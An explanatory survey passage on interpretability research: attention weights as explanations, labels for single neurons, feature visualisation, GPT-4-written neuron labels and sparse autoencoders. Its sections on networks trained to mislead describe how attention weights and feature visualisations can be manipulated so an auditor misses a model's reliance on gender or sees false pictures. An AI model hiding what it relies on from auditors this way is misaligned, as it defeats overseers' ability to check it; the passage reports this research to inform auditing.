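Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the invented weights. A network computes its attention weights using parameters it learns jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from these parameters and searched for new weights separately for each text. The average film review in one of their datasets has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same number, and a search can be expected to find one.

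Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, on six of the same classification tasks. The simplest was to train the network with equal weight on every word. If it does as well as before, attention contributes nothing on that task and there is nothing to explain. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts, and they dropped both sets. One of these, which separates posts about baseball from posts about hockey, had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations, so part of the evidence against attention came from a task where attention made little difference.

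Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting points to find out how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences, but on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes they varied so much that the very different weights Jain and Wallace had found looked less remarkable.

For the third test they built a simpler network that sees each word in isolation, and forced it to use fixed weights from elsewhere. The fourth produced a fairer kind of rival. Instead of searching text by text, they trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while its weights moved as far away as possible. Such networks exist. On all four remaining datasets they found one whose weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average and whose F1 score was about as good. But when Wiegreffe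 and Pinter gave the simple network the weights of such rivals, it mostly did badly:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial rival | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

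These F1 scores show that ordinary training produces weights that mark useful words, and that most rivals lack this property. The diabetes comparison is less fair than the others because that rival's own score had fallen to 0.690. The result also doesn't settle the disputed claim, because weights that help a second network reveal something about the task, but the first network may still have used other information. Simonyan and colleagues' success in locating objects with gradient maps had the same limitation.

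### The only reason or a possible reason

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace wanted attention weights to give *the* reason for a prediction, so they counted it against a set of weights if very different weights would have led to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that people offer attention as "an explanation; not the explanation". They cited definitions by Cynthia Rudin and Mark Riedl on which an explanation only has to be a plausible reconstruction of a decision, like the stories people tell to justify their earlier actions. By that standard, a second explanation does not make the first one false, and human readers have to judge how plausible each is.

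But a reason can be merely "possible" in two senses, and the defence is much better in the first. A review that contains both "awful" and "a waste of time" gives the network two sufficient reasons to classify it as negative, so shading that marks only one of them is incomplete but correct. Jain and Wallace granted that some of their alternative weights might be of this kind. In the second sense, a possible reason is one that a reader finds believable, whether or not the network used it. Attention weights can provide such reasons, but these are of no use to anyone who wants to know what the network computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged this, writing that their results should give pause to researchers who look to attention for one true, faithful account.

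Jain and Wallace treated the invented weights as rival explanations, but this fails because the network would never produce those weights. Their shuffling experiment supports a more modest conclusion, which survives the reply because it does not need rival explanations. If shuffling the weights does not change the output, the output did not depend on which word had the most weight. Someone who says "it called the review negative because it gave most weight to *waste*" is then wrong about that review, whatever weights other networks might learn.

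### Networks trained to mislead

An explanation that is believable but false can mislead an auditor. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had used the attention weights on words such as "he" and "she" to check for bias in networks that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that a dishonest developer could defeat such a check. They trained networks to tell surgeons from other physicians on data in which gender was a strong clue. Accuracy was about 96 per cent with the gender words and about 93 per cent without them. The ordinary BiLSTM put half of its attention weight on the gender words. The manipulated version put less than 0.1 per cent on them and was just as accurate.

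They then showed three graduate students 50 shaded biographies from each network and asked whether gender had influenced the predictions. The students answered yes for 66 per cent of the ordinary network's predictions and for none of the manipulated network's. The students also rated how well the shading captured the real factors, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the manipulated network's shading 2.67, not far below the ordinary network's 3.00. The panel was small, but the students agreed with each other almost perfectly.

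The networks kept using gender information in two ways. Recurrent encoders passed it to neighbouring words before the attention layer. In a related task, identifying a person's gender from pronouns, the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero, and the manipulated BiLSTM was still right more than 99 per cent of the time. A network without an encoder could not pass information between words, so it made the pronouns' vectors larger. In the three-word example, a weight of 0.01 on a vector of −200 contributes about as much as a weight of 0.67 on a vector of −3.

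The experiment rules out attention weights as evidence in an audit where the developer has a motive to mislead, unless the auditor also knows how the developer trained the network. It does not suggest that attention weights mask a network's reliance on a word when nobody has trained them to.

### Attention in transformers

Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have since replaced recurrent networks. A transformer has attention in every layer, usually with many attention heads per layer, each computing its own weights. The base version of BERT, an early transformer, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Serrano and Smith had cautioned that their results might not apply to such designs.

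The basic problem does carry over to transformers, because each layer mixes information between positions and the next layer attends to the mixture. Pruthi and colleagues also manipulated BERT's attention, after blocking the paths by which information about gender words could reach the rest of the text. The largest share of weight that any head gave to those words fell from 99.7 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 97 per cent.

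Some researchers tried to make attention weights more faithful explanations. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals, including one by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues to consider each vector's size as well as its weight, which would expose the trick with the enlarged pronouns. It also cites Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, who questioned why anyone should try to make attention faithful when saliency methods already exist for that purpose. Saliency methods have difficulties of their own, however, so switching to them helps less than it might seem.

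Attention weights have held up better as a first clue to what a single head does than as an explanation of why the network gave an output. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) notes that some heads in BERT attend to a fixed distance back, or from one word to another in a particular grammatical relation to it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, reports that researchers in mechanistic interpretability still present attention patterns much as others did before them, but more often confirm them by intervening on the network. The best-known example is the induction head. After the text A B A B A, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier A, which helps the model predict B. The pattern of weights suggests this hypothesis, and researchers can test it by switching heads off, as they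 do when they trace whole circuits.

Recent experiments on language models further support the second step. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes produce a word after being told not to. In the hardest cases, the model on average attended no more to the forbidden word, and no less to "Do not", when it failed than when it succeeded. The forbidden word got an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" got 0.006 in both.

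Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed the weights directly in GPT-2 and other small models. They raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, because earlier work suggested that these tokens help a model keep track of context. The weight on them rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Two models behaved as before, a third seemed to get slightly worse, and in a fourth, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Adding commas at clause boundaries did improve predictions, so the tokens themselves matter. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens contribute through what their vectors contain rather than through how much attention they receive. The evidence for this is thin, because they ran two of the models with only two random seeds each, and they checked the rise in weight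 at a distance of five tokens but not at the 40 to 90 tokens where they looked for effects. Raising scores uniformly across all heads also reveals little about any single head with a specific job.

Some researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a network that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and presents its weights on the sentences of the case as a useful, though not exclusive, explanation. The paper tests this by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the prediction changes. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it can show that those sentences mattered. But other sentences with low weights may have mattered as much, as they often did in Serrano and Smith's networks.

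The claim that the most heavily weighted word is the reason for the output has been refuted as a general rule. It still holds in a narrower form when the encoder mixes words little or not at all, and even with recurrent encoders the weights are a noisy guide to what matters to the attention layer. When a second trained network makes the same predictions with very different weights, the weights don't provide a unique explanation of those predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that learned weights tend to mark words useful for the task still stands. Claims about individual heads in current models start from the same kind of evidence, but those that researchers have confirmed by intervention no longer depend on it alone.

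## Labels for single neurons, taken from their strongest inputs

To learn what a single neuron does, researchers often start with the inputs that activate it most. They run many images or sentences through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation, and name the neuron after whatever the top ten or so have in common. If the top ten images all show table lamps, they call it a "lamp detector".

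Labelling a neuron "lamp" can mean that lamps produce its strongest activations, that it responds only to lamps, or that the network uses it to recognise lamps. The top ten images are direct evidence only about the strongest activations. They do not show what produces moderate activations or whether any later layer uses the neuron.

### Scoring a label by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then studied the units of image classifiers. Each unit is a convolutional filter, which produces a map of activations for each image. For each unit, they set a threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions in the whole collection, and marked the areas above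 it. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both the marked area and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them)

Both counts cover the whole collection. A unit is classed as a detector if its score for any concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after the concept with the highest score.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both groups. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 200 = 3,800 pixels, and the score is 200/3,800, or 0.053. If no other concept scores higher, the unit counts as a lamp detector, although four-fifths of the pixels it marks are not lamps and it misses 93 per cent of the lamp pixels. Some of this mismatch is harmless, since activation maps are coarse and don't follow an object's outline, but the word "detector" still suggests something much more reliable.

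Bau and colleagues also asked people whether a label described most of a unit's 15 most active image regions. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human-written ones. For the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already accepted a human description, and the raters saw only each unit's strongest responses.

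Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are special. They treated the 256 units of an AlexNet layer as the axes of a 256-dimensional space and rotated the axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. AlexNet's own units therefore match human concepts much better than arbitrary mixtures do, which would be hard to explain if the labels came only from the labelling procedure. But a network that reverses the rotation before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs, so the match with human concepts is not what makes the network accurate.

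### The sentiment neuron

In the same month, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI reported the best-known labelled neuron in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, then trained a simple classifier on the values of these units to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They found the neuron through its large weight in the classifier, not through its strongest inputs.

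A threshold on this one unit classified 92.30 per cent of full-length film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that a single number contains almost everything the model retains about sentiment. They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. The network produced positive reviews at 1 and negative ones at −1, although the negative ones sometimes included a positive sentence. This experiment is much better evidence than a list of strong inputs, because it shows that changing the unit changes the network's output.

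Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers with and without the unit and measured their accuracy in per cent:

| Units given to the classifier | Film-review sentences (Stanford) | Film-review sentences (Rotten Tomatoes) | Product reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
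| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each. On the Stanford sentences, most of these outperformed a classifier that used only the sentiment neuron. They concluded that good classification doesn't require the neuron and that the model stores a meaningful amount of sentiment information elsewhere.

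That is correct, but it weakens the original claim less than it may seem to. A single unit that does almost as well as a hundred random ones is remarkable, and the label can be right even if other units carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input and left the language model intact, so their result does not show whether the unit steers the text. It does show that sentiment is not located in one place, so deleting the neuron would leave most of the model's information about sentiment intact.

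When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network, the neuron also reappeared, but with its sign reversed. They found that adding "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. The network's final activations evidently depend heavily on the last few words, which is consistent with Radford and colleagues' description of the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment.

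### Selective neurons and accuracy

If a network depends on neurons with clear meanings, removing those neurons should hurt it most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this for neurons that respond mainly to one of the classes a network has to recognise. They measured class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

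where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron with an average of 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

They then set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing less selective neurons tended to do more damage, though this came almost entirely from the early layers. In a larger network trained on everyday photographs, removing highly selective neurons again did no more harm than removing others.

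*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing one neuron at a time can miss the importance of neurons that have backups. When another group removed many units together, the results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by adding a training penalty that discourages selectivity. They found that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes makes them worse. But in their follow-up work, cited in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), more selectivity made networks more robust to deliberately deceptive inputs, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural distortions.

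The 2023 paper also found that selectivity matters for learning in the first stages of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, combine these findings to argue that researchers should study how networks develop instead of only examining finished ones. On their account, selective neurons are left over from early training, and researchers mistook this side effect for the key to understanding the finished network.

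Biderman and colleagues go somewhat beyond the experiments. They write that selective neurons damage performance, but Leavitt and Morcos found this only in some cases. Biderman and colleagues also equate class-selective neurons with neurons that have a single meaning, but a neuron that responds to whiskers on cats, dogs and seals has a clear label despite its low class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested neurons of this kind. Even if a cat neuron is a leftover from early training, it may still respond to cats.

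### One neuron, several meanings

Repeating the procedure on different texts challenged the labels more directly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this using the list of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces as a summary of a sentence, treating each position in the list as a neuron. Neuron 221 in that paper matches Hendrycks and Hiscott's third example of failure, the BERT neuron whose meaning vanished.

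The questions from the website Quora that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most described historical events and opened with a date, and those from novels were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who looked at only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

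To find out how common this is, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained a neuron's strongest inputs or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the annotators were not just imagining patterns. But both also found one in 27 of 33 sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four text collections.

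Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of texts occupies its own region of the 768-dimensional space, and similar sentences lie close together. Whatever direction one picks, the ten most extreme sentences in a collection are therefore likely to resemble each other. Similarly, the ten northernmost households in one town may all belong to farmers, and those in another to students. This would happen because similar people tend to live near each other, not because living in the north has anything to do with farming or studying.

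Differences in tests and networks may explain why the BERT study's finding that neurons are no easier to label than random directions seems to contradict Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment. Bau and colleagues counted matches with a fixed list of concepts, while the BERT annotators could report any pattern they saw, and some found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others. The positions in BERT's summary also take both positive and negative values, unlike neurons that stay at zero until something activates them. Neither result can safely be applied to all networks.

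Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. For about 2 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased, in all four collections. Chance alone would produce about 1.7 per cent in a single collection and almost none in all four. The words with the most such trends were mostly common, such as "can", "is" and "was". The ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly are a poor way to find these meanings, because any ten similar sentences share many other properties too.

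### Images built to activate a neuron

For image networks, researchers can build an input that strongly activates a neuron instead of searching for one. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The result, called a feature visualisation, often looks like a dreamlike texture with recognisable parts.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to the network can make these pictures show anything. They added a small group of units to a standard classifier, including one that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualisation. A modified neuron might still respond to feathers in photographs but respond to something else during visualisation, so that its picture shows a doughnut or the *Mona Lisa*. Replacing every visualisation in the last layer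 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second method gave all 512 units of a layer in another network nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy. As with manipulated attention weights, an auditor who does not trust the developer should not rely on such evidence.

Ordinary developers rarely do this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified network. If a visualisation for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They compared the activations layer by layer. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for photographs of a class were about as similar to those for its visualisations as to those for photographs of other classes. The similarity between photographs and visualisations of the same class rose only in the last third. They tested visualisations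 only of neurons in the last layer, whose correct labels they knew, and visualisations of neurons in early layers might do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better pictures would not solve the problem. Two neurons can respond most strongly to the same image and behave differently on every other one. No rule that uses only a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and the images that produce them, can guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint of those two values. This holds for neural networks in general and even for many much simpler functions. Like Bilodeau's theorem on attributions, the result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be more predictable. They still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it.

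### Labels written by GPT-4

Reading top inputs by hand is slow, and in 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated it. GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activations on them and wrote a short label for the neuron, such as "days of the week". It then used the label to predict the neuron's activations on further passages, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The team labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6 per cent, scored 0.8 or more.

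Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited 300 of these best labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). (Christopher Potts, a co-author, defends the field's record.) They took each label to mean that the neuron is active on text that fits the label and on no other text. One set of test sentences contained words that fitted the label, and another contained words that activated the neuron. Neurons were active on 64 per cent of the examples that fitted their labels, and only 50 per cent of the examples that activated them fitted the labels. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but did not respond to "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

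A label can get a high score from GPT-4 despite such errors because the scoring used only ten passages per neuron, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The error shows only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is

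1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the label will almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the GPT-4 score was no guide to the F1 score (the correlation was −0.1), although with only scores above 0.8 in the sample, a weak relation would be hard to see.

The audit is stricter than the original claim in that it counts any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues said that a high score means the label accounts for most of the neuron's *strongest* activations. A label could describe those accurately and still fail the audit because the neuron also has many weak responses to other things. Those weak responses would still be a problem for someone who wanted to use the neuron as a detector.

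Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the neurons as the labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activation with the value from a prompt about another year should change the answer to match. They found little or no effect for any of the labels they tested. Since they replaced one neuron at a time, other parts of the network could have compensated and hidden a small contribution, but the result rules out the simple claim that "this is the neuron for years".

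Groups of neurons did better than single neurons. A linear formula trained on sixteen neurons with similar labels reached an F1 score of 0.73, but one trained on sixteen random neurons reached 0.69. Similarly, a hundred random units could replace the sentiment neuron. In both cases, the information was spread so widely that almost any sufficiently large group of neurons contained much of it.

### More features than neurons

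A popular explanation for these failures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Suppose a network with two neurons has to represent three features. Cats activate only neuron 1 and cars activate only neuron 2, each with a strength of 1. Contracts activate both neurons with a strength of 0.7. A cat and a car together would look much like a contract, but if the three features rarely occur in the same input, such mistakes are rare and the network needs one fewer neuron.

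The strongest inputs for neuron 1 are about cats in an ordinary collection of texts and about contracts in a collection of legal documents. The label "cats" is correct for the strongest activations but wrong for many of the weaker ones. If someone switches neuron 1 off, neuron 2 still carries some information about contracts. So one assumption explains why labels change between datasets, why neurons respond to things outside their label, and why removing a single neuron has little effect.

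The evidence fits superposition well but is not conclusive. Simple redundancy, in which several neurons carry the same information, would also make single neurons dispensable. In BERT, the clustering of similar sentences already explains the changing labels. Superposition also does not explain why a neuron labelled "days of the week" fails to respond to "Thursday"; that label may just be too broad. If superposition is the main cause, however, the single neuron is the wrong unit to label, and researchers should look for features spread across many neurons, which sparse autoencoders are meant to find.

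Biderman and colleagues have another reason to look beyond single neurons. They cite a study by Curt Tigges and colleagues in which the general mechanism behind a behaviour stayed the same during training and across model sizes, but the neurons involved kept changing. A correct label for one neuron may therefore be no help in understanding the next version of the same model.

### Neuron labels that remain

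The neuron labels that still seem most credible are supported by more evidence than the neurons' strongest inputs. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves at particular angles. They tested the neurons with artificial curves, traced the weights that produce the response, and built working replacements by hand. Gabriel Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and written words. When a neuron responds to such different inputs, its label is less likely to reflect the quirks of one dataset, but the neuron may still respond to other things.

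Research has refuted two assumptions as general rules: that a neuron's strongest inputs reveal its meaning, and that a network depends most on its class-selective neurons. GPT-4's best labels hold only as rough descriptions of strong activations. The sentiment neuron does predict sentiment and steer the text, but the network also stores sentiment elsewhere. Each text collection supported a different label for BERT's neuron 221. Bau and colleagues' finding that single units in AlexNet match human concepts far better than random mixtures still stands, and a follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reached the same conclusion.

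Researchers still base labels on the strongest inputs, though they now often label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons and have a language model write the labels. Switching to features removes the problem of superposition if each feature really has a single meaning, but not the problems of looking at only one dataset or only at the strongest activations.

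## Sparse autoencoder features, judged by reconstruction and readability

Sparse autoencoders are the most popular method for separating features that share neurons. Researchers train the autoencoder, a second network, on the activations of the network they are studying, then label the autoencoder's units instead of the original neurons.

### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations x from one layer, converts it into a much longer list z, and tries to rebuild x from z. Each number in z is the activation of one unit, and each unit has a direction d, which is a list of numbers as long as x. To rebuild x, the autoencoder multiplies each direction by its unit's activation and adds up the results, together with a fixed offset:

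x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The numbers in z are never negative, and most of them should be zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over millions or billions of examples:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that this term keeps the autoencoder from producing tidy labels that lose what the activations contain. The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more units than x has entries could copy x perfectly in countless ways, most of them no easier to read than the neurons. Training usually also fixes the length of every direction at 1, because long directions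 would allow tiny activations and therefore a tiny penalty. Some newer designs, such as TopK, have no penalty and instead keep only the k most active units.

In the earlier example of superposition, a network with two neurons represented cats as (1, 0), cars as (0, 1) and contracts as (0.7, 0.7). An autoencoder could rebuild the contract vector from a cat unit and a car unit, each with an activation of 0.7, at a penalty of 1.4λ. A third unit with the direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it with a single activation of 0.99, at a penalty of 0.99λ. Training therefore favours a separate unit for contracts, so researchers expected the method to fix the problem with neuron labels. The label "contracts" would fit the new unit in any collection of texts, whereas the best label for neuron 1 depended on the collection.

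A sparse autoencoder's training objective has no term for meaning or the network's output, so if the units are readable, or change the output as their labels suggest, that is additional evidence for them.

### The case for features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made a detailed case for the method. They studied a very small language model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 units.

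One of its features responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25 per cent at the weakest activations to 98 per cent at strong ones. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic. When the researchers held a feature at a high value while the model generated text, the text matched the feature's label. No neuron responded to Arabic in the same way. The researchers found only one example of Arabic among the 20 strongest inputs of every neuron.

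*Towards Monosemanticity* examined a few features in detail, chosen because they were easy to check, so the researchers also rated a wider sample. One of them scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, which avoids the main weakness of labels based only on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

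Other groups soon applied the method to larger models. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* reports that a single anger feature steered the text of GPT-2 XL better than an existing method, but the results for weddings were mixed.

Bricken and colleagues mainly claimed that features have a single meaning much more often than neurons do. They took no position on whether a network is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description added afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) went further, suggesting that the method might recover the network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*,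 recall the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model will never lie, a plan that requires a single correct list.

### Readable features from random weights

Bricken and colleagues had already run a version of the test that discredited some saliency maps. They shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Some of its features responded to single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

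Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made random versions of the networks by replacing the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on both the trained and random versions. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether marked tokens were the ones on which the feature was active.

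In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' result. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, and the scores fell to about chance.

Part of the explanation is that a random network still gives each word a consistent vector, and its random weights do not erase the differences between words. If the activations are a sum of a few features, x = Dz, then a random weight matrix W turns them into Wx = (WD)z, where the same features are active but in new directions. So if an autoencoder finds a "Wednesday" feature in a random network, the label may be accurate, but the feature's high score does not show that the network learned anything about Wednesdays. Similarly, guided backpropagation redrew the input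 image, so the structure people saw came from the input.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores had not captured. In random networks, most features were active on only one or a few different tokens. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders succeed on trained models, not that they fail. Their test also does not affect the evidence from steering and setting features to zero, because a random network produces no sensible text to steer.

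### Autoencoders that barely learn

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested four designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, but one of these three found only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK, the fourth design, found 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version with a few common features and many rare ones, all four designs accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features, and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all common ones.

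Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many combinations of 20 can approximate the same list of activations. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in real text, but Korznikov and colleagues reasonably expect correlations to make the task harder.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with parts of them frozen at random values. The results look bad for sparse autoencoders, because these restricted versions scored about as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 versus 0.90 for readable labels, 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting a concept, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

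But these figures come mostly from a version that was far from random. Its directions could move during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. A direction can meet that condition and still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

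Fully frozen directions did worse on most measures. For one design, they explained 58 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder. In the editing test they scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74. But they matched an ordinary autoencoder, at 0.70, in detecting a concept with a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of units, some will match a given concept by chance. This makes the detection score nearly useless as evidence that an autoencoder has learned real features, though the editing score retains some value. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict against the method.

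### Several lists of features for one network

Paulo and Belrose tested more directly whether there is a single correct list of features. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 units, on the same layer of a Pythia model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair units across the two autoencoders so that the average similarity within pairs was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its weights for reading the activations and its direction for rebuilding them each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's.

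By that standard, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature paired with it in the other autoencoder was largely unrelated.

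Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed with each other more than TopK ones did, and earlier studies had found more than 90 per cent agreement between small autoencoders of the older kind on GPT-2. Agreement would not show that the features are the network's own, since a method with a consistent bias can find the same wrong features every time. Disagreement is more informative, because at most one of two conflicting lists of features can be complete and correct.

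Bricken and colleagues had a possible explanation for such differences. They conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited size would return an ideal list of features, and that smaller ones return summaries of that list. When they increased the number of units from 512 to 4,096, for example, one feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) split into three. If the conjecture is right, independent runs should agree more as autoencoders grow, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less. Longer training did raise agreement, so some of the disagreement between large autoencoders could come from stopping training too early.

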